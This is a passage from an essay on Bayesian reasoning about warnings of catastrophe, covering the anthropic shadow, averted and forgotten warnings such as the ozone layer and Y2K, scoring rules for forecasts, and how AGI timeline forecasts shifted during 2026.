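A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that Jack had no chance of finding a fatal eruption, so he shouldn't treat its absence as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Thomas answers by imagining Jill, who lives on Mars, where no eruption on Earth can hurt her. She has studied the Earth's history and would have noticed if life there had died out.

Jill should count the Earth's survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. But she and Jack can share everything they know about volcanoes, fossils and each other. Once they have, the only important difference between them is that each knows which of the two they are. Anyone who tells Jack to ignore his survival has to explain why that difference should make them disagree about how rare fatal eruptions are on Earth.

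Thomas also thinks the fishing net is a misleading comparison, because we naturally assume that the size of its holes has nothing to do with what lives in the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, its large holes would be good evidence that the pond contained no small fish, even though the net could never have caught one. Our existence is more like this second net, because it depends on how dangerous the planet is.

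### A blue sky and two guns

Toby Crisford makes a similar case in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that predates Thomas's paper. He imagines a planet where catastrophes kill nobody, but each has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue. On average, planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than expected from their true rate, so the inhabitants might think they should raise their estimate of that rate.

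They would be mistaken, for the same reason as in Jack's case. Whatever the rate of catastrophes, a blue sky means their record probably contains unusually few, but it is also evidence that the rate is low. Once they have counted the past catastrophes, they can ignore the colour of the sky. Crisford then asks why extinction should be any different.

One reader, Jonas Moss, initially defended the idea that our survival hides how often catastrophes happen. Moss said that we can never find ourselves in a world without people, so we should reason as if someone had promised to show us only worlds with blue skies.

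Crisford answered with a thought experiment about Russian roulette. You choose at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. If you must play again, should you keep the same gun?

If surviving the first round is no evidence about which gun is dangerous, you have no reason to prefer either gun for the second. But a player who always keeps the first gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, whereas one who always switches has only about a 0.1 per cent chance, because switching means facing the dangerous gun once. An outsider would therefore bet on the player who keeps the first gun.

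Moss found this persuasive and withdrew the defence. It seemed incoherent to take survival as given when estimating the risk, but not when deciding what to do about it. Moss was still uncomfortable pretending that we could have observed our own non-existence.

This discomfort is understandable, but we can apply Bayes' rule even if no one could observe the alternative, as long as the evidence we have was more probable under one hypothesis than under the other.

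### Which observers you might have been

Our survival can again hide how often catastrophes happen if we make two further assumptions. One is that the universe contains a very large number of inhabited planets. Some will then still have people after ten centuries even if all are dangerous, so it is unsurprising under either hypothesis that somebody has survived this long.

The other assumption is about which observers you could have been. Some philosophers say you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, a principle called the self-sampling assumption. The shadow works as Ćirković and colleagues describe only if that group is limited to people at the same point in their planet's history as you. If you could only have been someone living after ten centuries of survival, you learn nothing about how often catastrophes happen from seeing that the last ten centuries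 were safe.

A larger group gives a different answer, because you might then have lived earlier, on a planet that later died. A rival principle, the self-indication assumption, counts your existence as evidence for worlds with more observers in them. Applied to the dangerous and safe worlds, with many planets of equal and constant population, the options give these results:

| How you think of yourself | Likelihood ratio for the safe world |
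|---|---|
| A random person from the eleventh century of any planet | 1 |
| A random person from the first eleven centuries | 177 |
| A random person from all of history, including the future | 19 |
| Someone more likely to exist where there are more people (self-indication) | 926 |

Only the first row gives the full shadow. The third row is lower than the second because of the doomsday argument, the idea that humanity probably won't last very long, since otherwise it would be surprising to find ourselves so early in its history. Many philosophers reject this argument, but even if we accept it, the evidence favours the safe world by 19 to 1.

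Crisford thinks such a narrow group is arbitrary. It's also hard to define outside a toy model, because aliens on other planets would need to be at "the same point" in their history as us, and we could measure that from the formation of the planet, the origin of life or the beginning of language. The shadow depends heavily on which group we choose, although Bostrom, who co-wrote the paper on it, had argued in an earlier book that scientific conclusions of this kind shouldn't.

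Thomas avoids choosing a group. He thinks that in ordinary situations, where people know who they are, they should match their beliefs to known chances. If a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, Jack should give heads a probability of 50 per cent before he sees how it lands, even if the result will affect how many people ever live. Thomas has no firm view about what people should believe when they don't know who or where they are. He admits this will be one of the more controversial parts of his argument.

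In the comments on Rose's forum post about Thomas's paper (2024), Scott Alexander suggested that the shadow might survive on these two assumptions. The universe probably does contain many planets, and he thought that reasoning about such questions at all might require strange groups of observers. Another commenter, trammell, doubted that anyone had ever argued for the principle the shadow would need, and expected most people to find its implications even stranger than those of the usual principles. Lukas Finnveden called the narrow group "kind of a wild reference class" and, after a brief search, didn't think the 2010 paper had argued for it.

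Alexander also raised a case in which selection clearly matters. Most planets can't support life, but every observer who evolves on a planet will find that theirs can. So we can't conclude from the Earth's long, safe history that most planets are safe. Ćirković was right about this when he first asked about planets in general. But that history is still evidence about the Earth, which our future depends on.

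### Planets that nobody lives on

We can partly avoid the dispute by using evidence that would exist whether or not we had been lucky. Astronomers have found the paths of about 95 per cent of asteroids more than a kilometre wide. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports a 1 in 120,000 chance that one will hit us in the next century, an estimate that comes from this work and doesn't require counting old craters.

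In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for similar evidence about stranger disasters, such as black holes or exotic matter swallowing the Earth. They accept that our own survival can't rule these out. But we could have evolved even if Mars or Jupiter had been destroyed, unless the cause had destroyed the Earth too, so the survival of other planets is useful evidence. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in this way in 4.6 billion years. If one had, we would still detect its gravity. The existence of very old stars also supports the conclusion that such disasters are rare.

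This test doesn't work for one possible disaster. Physicists have speculated that empty space might be unstable and could change into a different state, destroying everything in a bubble that grows at the speed of light. We couldn't see this happen elsewhere, because the light from it would reach us at the same moment as the bubble.

Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the age of the Earth. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, when many other habitable planets already existed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble reached them. Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, and τ the average time between disasters in one place. The formation times that observers find should then follow:

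f(t) × e^(−t/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

If τ is short, observers are unlikely to find themselves on a planet as young as ours. The researchers concluded with 95 per cent confidence that τ is more than 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9 per cent confidence that it is more than 1.1 billion years. They combined this with the claim that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as particle accelerators would, which puts the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

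The physicists who defended the collider were therefore right that it was safe, even if we reject their argument from the Earth's survival. Thomas would count that survival as evidence too, which raises the 95 per cent limit from 2.5 to about 4.5 billion years, so the dispute about the shadow changes the limit here by less than a factor of two.

### How long it takes to get scientists

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, tried to put a limit on all natural risks to humanity together, including unknown ones. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction is μ, the probability of lasting t years is:

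e^(−μt)

If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had only about a one in a million chance of surviving the 200,000 years it has existed. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" therefore concludes that the natural risk is almost certainly lower. It estimates that the risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, or below 1 in 870,000 if we count the 2 million years since the genus *Homo* appeared.

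Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then checked how far the shadow might weaken these limits. Early humans couldn't date fossils or estimate risks, so perhaps only species that have survived a long time produce observers who can. They modelled the arrival of such observers in four ways.

In the simplest model, observers are equally likely to appear in any year, and the shadow hardly changes the limits on the yearly risk of extinction. The limit of 1 in 87,000 rises to about 1 in 53,000 at most, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. If the risk were very high, the few species that produced observers would have to do so unusually quickly, before something killed them. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, typical observers would find that their species had existed for only about 1,000 years, but ours has existed for 200,000.

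The anthropic shadow is strong only if observers almost never appear early. In the most extreme model, they always take a fixed time to develop. If that time were 200,000 years, every species of observers would find at least 200,000 safe years in its past, however dangerous its planet was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible because biological and cultural change nearly always involves some chance. They also point out that with an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have been very lucky to last 200,000 years. The chance would be e⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 485 million (they give 1 in 200 million).

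Thomas thinks even their small corrections are unnecessary. They take it as given that observers appeared at some point, and ask only what further evidence our 200,000 years of survival provide. But humanity lasting long enough to produce observers is also evidence of a low risk, and when he includes it, he gets the original limits again.

Fossils of other species provide a further check, since most of those species could have died out without affecting whether we exist. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that their limits agree with how long other mammals and human-like species have typically lasted. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins pass on a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation is fragile in ways earlier human societies were not, so natural hazards may affect it differently.

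### The missing near misses

If disasters often wiped out whole species of observers, slightly weaker disasters should have nearly wiped out many others. Survivors can find traces of these near misses, so their survival doesn't completely hide how often disasters happen.

Suppose disasters strike at random and one in ten kills everyone, while the other nine are near misses that leave a few survivors. A 50 per cent risk of extinction per century would then require about seven disasters per century, and people who had survived ten centuries should find about 62 near misses in their records. With a 1 per cent risk per century, they should find about one. These numbers hold even if we take survival as given, because in this model the number of near misses doesn't depend on whether a fatal disaster also happened.

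Our record looks much more like the safe one. In 2010, Ćirković and colleagues described the Toba eruption as perhaps the only catastrophe that nearly ended humanity. According to one theory, it left only about 1,000 people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that more recent evidence makes it unlikely that humanity came so close to extinction, and that volcanologists doubt whether any single eruption could kill everyone.

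This check works only for hazards that vary in strength. An unstable vacuum would either destroy everything or do nothing, so there would be no near misses, and we would have to rely on arguments like the one from the Earth's age.

Some writers still think the anthropic shadow matters. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would leave at least millions of years. He worries more that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, like a pin touching a balloon. This inference also depends on treating our survival as luck. If survival is evidence that the planet is stable, we have less reason to think a catastrophe is overdue.

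### Forecasts that survival can't excuse

Even if the anthropic shadow were as strong as its defenders say, it would hide only catastrophes that leave nobody to record them. Most of the famous failed predictions were of events that would have left witnesses. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, as Ehrlich predicted, billions of others would have known about it. Some Europeans would have survived the air war that Baldwin feared would destroy European civilisation. Miller's followers expected to be there to see Christ return in 1844.

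Some predictions of extinction can also fail in ways that survivors can see. If Yudkowsky had been right that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, people would probably have seen increasingly powerful machines in the years before. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, the technology for building objects atom by atom still hasn't been developed, so we can count his prediction as a failure without relying on our survival.

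A long and safe past is also weak evidence about a new danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' formula depends on t, how long humanity has faced the hazard, and they say that their limits don't guarantee anything about risks our ancestors didn't face. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years. If those weapons had carried a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity every year, we would still have had a 44 per cent chance of surviving this long. Our survival therefore favours an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent by only about 2 to 1.

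None of the hundred or so major inventions so far has killed everyone, which suggests that inventions rarely do, if we count our survival as evidence. If we take our survival as given, it is no evidence about the risk, though we can still consider how few inventions came close. Either way, this record helps us judge AI only if AI is similar to earlier inventions, and people who fear AI deny that it is.

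Nobody has yet lived alongside a machine far more capable than people, so our exposure time t to that hazard is zero, and the probability of surviving it so far is e⁰ = 1 whatever the annual risk would be. Our survival is therefore equally probable whether such a machine would be harmless or lethal, and both sides of the dispute about the anthropic shadow should assign that survival a likelihood ratio of 1.

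## How prevented, forgotten and undecided warnings distort the record

The record of past warnings can also mislead us for reasons other than the anthropic shadow, even when everyone survives. People may have prevented the harm or forgotten the warning, or it may be too early to tell whether the warner was right.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since ratified. It largely ended production of CFCs and similar gases.

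The worst ozone loss never happened, so a careless list-maker could count the warning about it as a false alarm. To judge whether the Montreal Protocol prevented that loss, we need to know what would have happened without it. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which ozone-depleting gases were unregulated and their production grew by 3 per cent a year. Compared with 1980, the simulated Earth loses 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone holds steady until about 2053 and then falls almost to zero within five years. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

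The later figures depend heavily on the assumption that production keeps growing by 3 per cent a year. At that rate it doubles about every 23 years, and people would surely have cut back at some point as the damage grew. The figure for 2020 depends less on this assumption, and a loss of 17 per cent would already have been serious.

A simulation's results depend on its chemistry, which researchers can now test against the ozone layer's recovery. If these gases caused the damage, ozone should return as they decline, at particular heights and in particular months. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) looked for that pattern. Wang's summary, *Detection and attribution in stratospheric ozone recovery*, reports that falling emissions explain most of the recovery and that natural variation alone is unlikely to have produced it, with 95 per cent confidence.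 The recovery is far from complete. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives about 2066 as the date when Antarctic ozone should be back to its 1980 level.

### The millennium bug

It is much harder to say what would have happened if nobody had repaired the two-digit dates behind the millennium bug, or Y2K. Programmers had talked about the problem since the 1980s. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan ordered a study in 1996, President Clinton set up a council in 1998, and later that year about 120 countries sent delegates to a meeting at the United Nations. By then, predictions ranged from wrong bills to the end of civilisation, and some people were storing water and tinned food. The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, and estimates of worldwide spending ran from $320 billion to $500 billion.

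Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists late Medicare payments, double charges on some credit cards, trouble with a spy satellite system and faults on emergency telephone lines. The committee concluded that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under the United Nations, also thought the repairs had averted a crisis, but admitted that the full extent of the threat "will never be known".

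Both bodies were judging an effort they had promoted. The Australian economist John Quiggin isn't neutral either, since he had mocked that effort in newspaper columns before 1 January 2000. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and most of Eastern Europe did little or nothing, yet neither Italy nor Eastern Europe had serious trouble. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35 per cent of the failures to come during 1999. Since no critical system failed that year, Quiggin thinks the best forecast for 2000 was also no critical failures. He would have let most organisations "fix on failure", which means repairing a program only after it goes wrong.

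Some people who had worked on the repairs were puzzled too. Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international Y2K group, said, "We expected there to be some significant blowouts" (Cult Education Institute, *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*).

Defenders of the spending have several replies. Poorer countries had fewer computers, and The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that they were more used to coping when things broke. Late starters could also do the work cheaply. In 1996 experts put repairs at $1 to $2 per line of code and expected the price to pass $4 by 1998, but automated tools cut the cost to a few cents. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software companies sent corrections all over the world, which protected people who had done nothing.

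Quiggin finds these replies weak because Italy was full of computers, and countries with the oldest software should have suffered most. He also asks why Australia didn't rely on American work if Italy could. This is a good argument against Australia's spending, but it doesn't show that everyone could have waited, because somebody had to find the faults and write the tools first.

The Cooperation Center tried to make the comparison fairer by adjusting each country's spending for the number of automated systems it had. It reported a range from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria and said the real differences were much smaller than they appeared, but that is still a 159-fold difference. Cheaper tools and hidden costs may explain part of it, but probably not all, and I doubt anyone in Sweden got 159 times the benefit.

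However, the comparison between countries can't show how bad the bug could have been, because every heavily computerised country made some repairs. Italy's were modest, but they covered its critical systems. Some countries may also have had more trouble than they admitted. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries.

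Tests of the machines are better evidence. People feared that power stations and lifts would stop because the chips inside them would fail. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of these chips to fail. After testing in the last months of 1999, they expected 0.001 per cent. The estimate fell because testing showed that the hazard was tiny, not because the chips had been repaired. The faults in ordinary software, by contrast, were real. Quiggin quotes a finding by President Clinton's council that over 70 per cent of companies had encountered Y2K faults before the date arrived. Most companies fixed them before the public noticed, which supports his view that waiting was often safe.

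It makes sense to score Y2K as two warnings. One, that civilisation would collapse, was false. The other, that unrepaired software would disrupt payments and records, was true, and people averted the harm, though they probably spent too much doing so. Even the research firm IDC, which complained about the hype, put the waste at $70 billion, as Barton reported in The New Zealand Herald. That is about 22 per cent of the $320 billion IDC thought the world had spent.

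### Why a warner's word is not enough

In December 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, told a small group of followers that a great flood was coming. When it didn't come, she announced that their all-night vigil had spread so much light that God had spared the world.

Any failed prophet can claim that the warning prevented the disaster, and the claim fits the facts perfectly. But its likelihood ratio is about 1, because someone who had invented the danger would say the same as readily as someone who had found a real one. Quiggin noticed a similar temptation among officials, who ran little risk in calling for Y2K repairs because a quiet New Year "could always be attributed to the success" of their programme.

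To count a disaster as averted, we therefore need evidence that would be surprising if the hazard were imaginary. Examples include a program that crashes when an engineer sets its clock forward to 2000, and ozone that returns where and when the chemistry predicts. The countermeasure must also have been able to stop the harm. The American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, for example, are a poor explanation for the absence of a pandemic, because none struck the countries that hadn't vaccinated.

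If we ignore prevention altogether, we get the base rate wrong, and we may also get the likelihood ratio wrong. Urgent warnings that ask people to act should lead to more action than mild ones. Suppose there are 100 true and 100 false warnings, and half of each group have the four features, so the real ratio is 1. People avert 20 of the 50 true warnings with the features, but only 5 of the 50 without them. A historian who counts every harmless outcome as a false warning will get this record:

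| | With the four features | Without them | Share with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm came ("true") | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| No harm came ("false") | 70 | 55 | 56% |

The historian's ratio is 0.4 / 0.56, or about 0.71. The features now make a warning look false only because warnings that had them persuaded people to prevent the harm.

### What people remember as an alarm

People came to remember Y2K mainly as a mistake. Quiggin cites a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers in which 63 per cent thought it had been mostly hype. He also found that over 100 of the 160 news stories that mentioned Y2K in October 2003 used it as an example of an unfounded scare, or referred to the boom in equipment sales and the slump that followed. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* asked whether it had been "the biggest global con of all time".

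Far fewer people remember the sober forecasts about Y2K than the famous prediction that civilisation would collapse. Before the date change, the US Department of Commerce said Y2K would have at most a temporary effect on American growth. That was right, but it made a dull story.

Warnings that come true can also disappear from the record, because people stop thinking of them as alarms. In October 2025 an essayist argued that the doomers of the past had often been right. They had predicted that some new invention or custom would destroy something they valued, and it did, but later generations didn't miss what was lost. The examples included reciting poetry, singing together for entertainment and letting children roam alone, all of which are less common than they used to be. Hardly anyone today would call these losses a catastrophe, though the people who feared them might have.

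Some readers objected that the essayist had hand-picked the examples. A sceptic could just as easily pick the Rapture that some Christians had expected the month before, or the fear that the game Dungeons & Dragons would turn children into satanists. Sceptics claim that people overestimate new dangers, and testing that claim requires collecting cases without knowing how they ended. Another reader complained that the essay was about moral and cultural decline, a much smaller harm than the death of everyone.

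I think both objections succeed. The examples show that true warnings can drop out of the record, but not how many have, and they are even weaker evidence about warnings of extinction.

Failures drop out as well. For every Paul Ehrlich there must be thousands of people whose predictions nobody wrote down. The effect on the base rate depends on which kind of warning people forget more often:

remembered odds = actual odds × (share of true warnings remembered / share of false warnings remembered)

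Suppose 30 of 100 warnings were true. If people remember 20 per cent of the true ones as alarms and 60 per cent of the false ones, they will recall 6 true and 42 false, and will think 12.5 per cent of alarms are true. If they instead remember 60 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones, they will recall 18 true and 14 false, and will think 56 per cent are true. The first case seems more likely for famous technological scares, and the second for the small predictions that analysts and bloggers make every day. Nobody has measured what share of true or false warnings people remember. Edward Lawless's collection of technology controversies largely avoids this problem of selective memory, because he chose his cases while many of the questions were still open.

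### A 3 per cent chance of an asteroid

Astronomers in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records that its estimate of that chance rose to 2.3 per cent and then, on 18 February 2025, to 3.1 per cent, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The estimate fell to 1.5 per cent the next day, to 0.28 per cent after another night's observations, and to 0.004 per cent within days. The European Space Agency (ESA) made its own estimate, which peaked at 2.8 per cent. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gives a final figure of 0.001 per cent.

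ESA (2025) said on the day of the peak that the rise was an expected result of better measurements, even though the rise and later fall look like an alarm that collapsed. If the places where the asteroid might be in 2032 are divided into 100 equally likely squares, with the Earth in one of them, the chance of an impact is 1 per cent. If new observations then rule out 70 of the other squares, the Earth is in one of the remaining 30, and the chance rises to 3.3 per cent. When astronomers find the right square, there is a 29 in 30 chance that it won't contain the Earth, in which case the chance of an impact drops to zero.

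So a correct 3 per cent forecast will usually end this way. The asteroid had reached Level 3 on the Torino scale, which rates the danger such objects pose from 0 to 10. According to Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* (2025), Level 3 means scientists expect further observations to bring the chance down to zero.

Astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 97 per cent chance of missing Earth, and it will miss. That outcome barely changes the odds that they were right rather than a rival who had said there was no danger at all, since it multiplies those odds by 0.97. A historian who has to sort every warning into true or false will probably still count this one as false.

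### Scoring a set of forecasts

We can learn much more about a forecaster's accuracy from many forecasts of 3 per cent than from one. If astronomers give 3 per cent to each of 100 asteroids, about three should hit. The probability that none would is 0.97 to the 100th power, or about 5 per cent, so 100 misses would be a reason to think the forecasts were too high. If there were only 20 asteroids, 20 misses would not be, because there is a 54 per cent chance of that even if every forecast is correct.

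Forecasters also use scoring rules, which give a penalty for each forecast and then take the average. If p is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

logarithmic score = average of −ln(probability given to what happened)

A lower score is better under both rules. Suppose that three of the 100 asteroids hit, and that four forecasters each gave the same probability to all of them:

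| Forecast for every asteroid | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0300 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.0299 | 0.21 |
| 3% | 0.0291 | 0.13 |
| 30% | 0.102 | 0.38 |

The 3 per cent forecaster scores better under both rules, even though 97 of the 100 asteroids missed. The Brier score gives forecasts of 3 per cent and zero nearly the same score, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on ordinary questions is much evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster far more for giving zero probability to an event that then happens.

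Astronomers can build such a set because they use the same method for every object, and ESA expects new telescopes to find many more like this one. Most warnings of catastrophe don't belong to such a set, so we have to either leave the single case undecided or judge the reasoning that produced the number.

### Warnings with no date

Many other warnings are still undecided. Of the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner checked, 32 were undecided. Some undecided warnings have a date, such as the warning that some Unix computer clocks will fail in 2038, but many have none.

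Undecided warnings affect the likelihood ratio for imminence. A warning can be confirmed whether or not it named a date, because everyone can see the harm when it arrives, but a false warning is much easier to refute if it named a deadline that has passed. Okamura gave no date for his tsunami, and we count him as right. If the tsunami had not come, we would probably still count his warning as undecided.

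Suppose that half of all true warnings and half of all false ones name a near date, so that a near date is no evidence either way. Suppose also that the harm has arrived in all the true cases. Of 100 false warnings, the 50 with near dates have all been refuted because those dates passed without the harm, but researchers have refuted only 10 of the other 50. Of the 60 warnings now judged false, 50 named a near date, or 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent of the true ones. The apparent ratio of true to false is therefore 0.5 / 0.83, or 0.6, the same as in the eight scored cases. Those eight had all been decided, so leaving out undecided warnings could explain some or all of the apparent difference in how often true and false warnings name a near date.

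### How to count the doubtful cases

Take a list of 20 warnings. Two came true, 12 failed, four may have been averted and two are still open. The base rate depends on what we do with the last six:

| Treatment of the doubtful cases | True warnings | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all six as false | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Leave out all six | 2 | 14 | 14% |
| Count the four as averted and the two open ones as false | 6 | 20 | 30% |
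| Count the four as averted and leave out the two open ones | 6 | 18 | 33% |
| Count all six as true | 8 | 20 | 40% |

Everyone in this example agrees about what happened on each date, but the odds at the bottom of the table are six times those at the top.

Leaving out the doubtful cases may look like the neutral choice, but it removes every possible success of prevention and keeps all the failures. It is better to give each case a probability. If a is the average probability that a possibly averted hazard was real, and b the average probability that an open warning is true, then:

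base rate = (2 + 4a + 2b) / 20

With a at 50 per cent and b at 10 per cent, the base rate is 21 per cent. Changing a requires evidence about the four cases, like the ozone measurements or the tests on Y2K chips. Moving a case between the true and false warnings also changes how common the four features are in each group, which means working out the likelihood ratio again.

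## How far warnings about AI have the four features

We can't yet count warnings about AI as true or false, but we can check how far they have the four features. The answer changed a good deal during 2026.

### Dates from 2027 to 2050

Some of the nearest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team if it could have only one. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

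Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has put a date on the harm itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone or something overthrowing the government. The magazine calls a date this near an outlier, since most people in the same circle expect such extreme risks in a few years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi is also alarmed, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting.

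The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel about AGI, which it defined as affordable AI that does nearly all the work of any mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional in the top tenth of that occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and a 20 per cent chance by 2039.

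| Forecaster | When | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

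The panel answered six months before the others, and AI progress quickly caught up with one of its shorter-term forecasts. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. The median answers were between three and four hours. One model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

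*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026, according to Mother Jones, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, using the company's AI. If the proof holds up, the panel was too cautious about mathematics, though that wouldn't show it is too cautious about everything else.

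Even 2050 is within most readers' lifetimes, so it counts as imminent. But a predicted date for AGI is a warning only if AGI is dangerous, and 57.5 per cent of the panel's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

### Moving a date before it passes

Herbert Armstrong set four dates for the end of the world, and critics could say that AI forecasters are doing the same. In the winter of 2025–26, The Guardian reported in a headline that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The expert was Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project.

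His colleague Eli Lifland replied by publishing the history of both men's forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). These are their medians for AGI, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not:

| When they gave it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
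| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both then moved their forecasts earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that can take over a company's programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Most of the reasons were new measurements, but one was a judgement. Kokotajlo found a new model so impressive that he lowered his estimate of the ability such a system would need.

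Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates both earlier and later, before any had passed, whereas Armstrong only ever moved his later, after the old one had failed.

Bayes' rule gives a stricter test. If T is the event that someone is forecasting and E is a piece of evidence they may soon see, then today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards:

P(T) = P(E) × P(T | E) + P(not E) × P(T | not E)

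Suppose you think AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, and that a report due next month has a 25 per cent chance of raising your estimate to 50 per cent. If the report doesn't raise it, your estimate must fall to 10 per cent, because 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20. If you expect to raise your estimate whatever the report contains, it is already too low. A prophet who keeps postponing the date makes the same kind of mistake, since anyone can predict that the next date will be later.

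The AI forecasters do better, but not perfectly. Kokotajlo's median moved only earlier between 2018 and 2022, and only later during 2025. Long runs in one direction suggest that each change was too small. Zvi makes this complaint about the people who suddenly moved their dates in November 2026, who he thinks should have done so months before. Forecasters also tend to change their dates at the same time. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes many experts who were sceptical in 2025 but by early 2026 were predicting an imminent explosion, while the technology just became a little more useful each month. So when several forecasters change their minds at once, it is weaker evidence than it looks.

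A predicted date can also slip innocently, just because time passes and the event hasn't happened. If you think AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2026 to 2035, your median is the end of 2030. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, eight years remain and your median moves to the end of 2031, although you have learned nothing else. Kokotajlo's median slipped by about three years during 2025, which is more than this effect alone can explain. He had also come to expect slower progress.

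### Marking their own scenario

*AI 2027* contained many predictions about 2025, which its authors later checked. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a simple method: write a detailed scenario, wait, measure how fast events are moving compared with it, and adjust the rest of the forecast to match.

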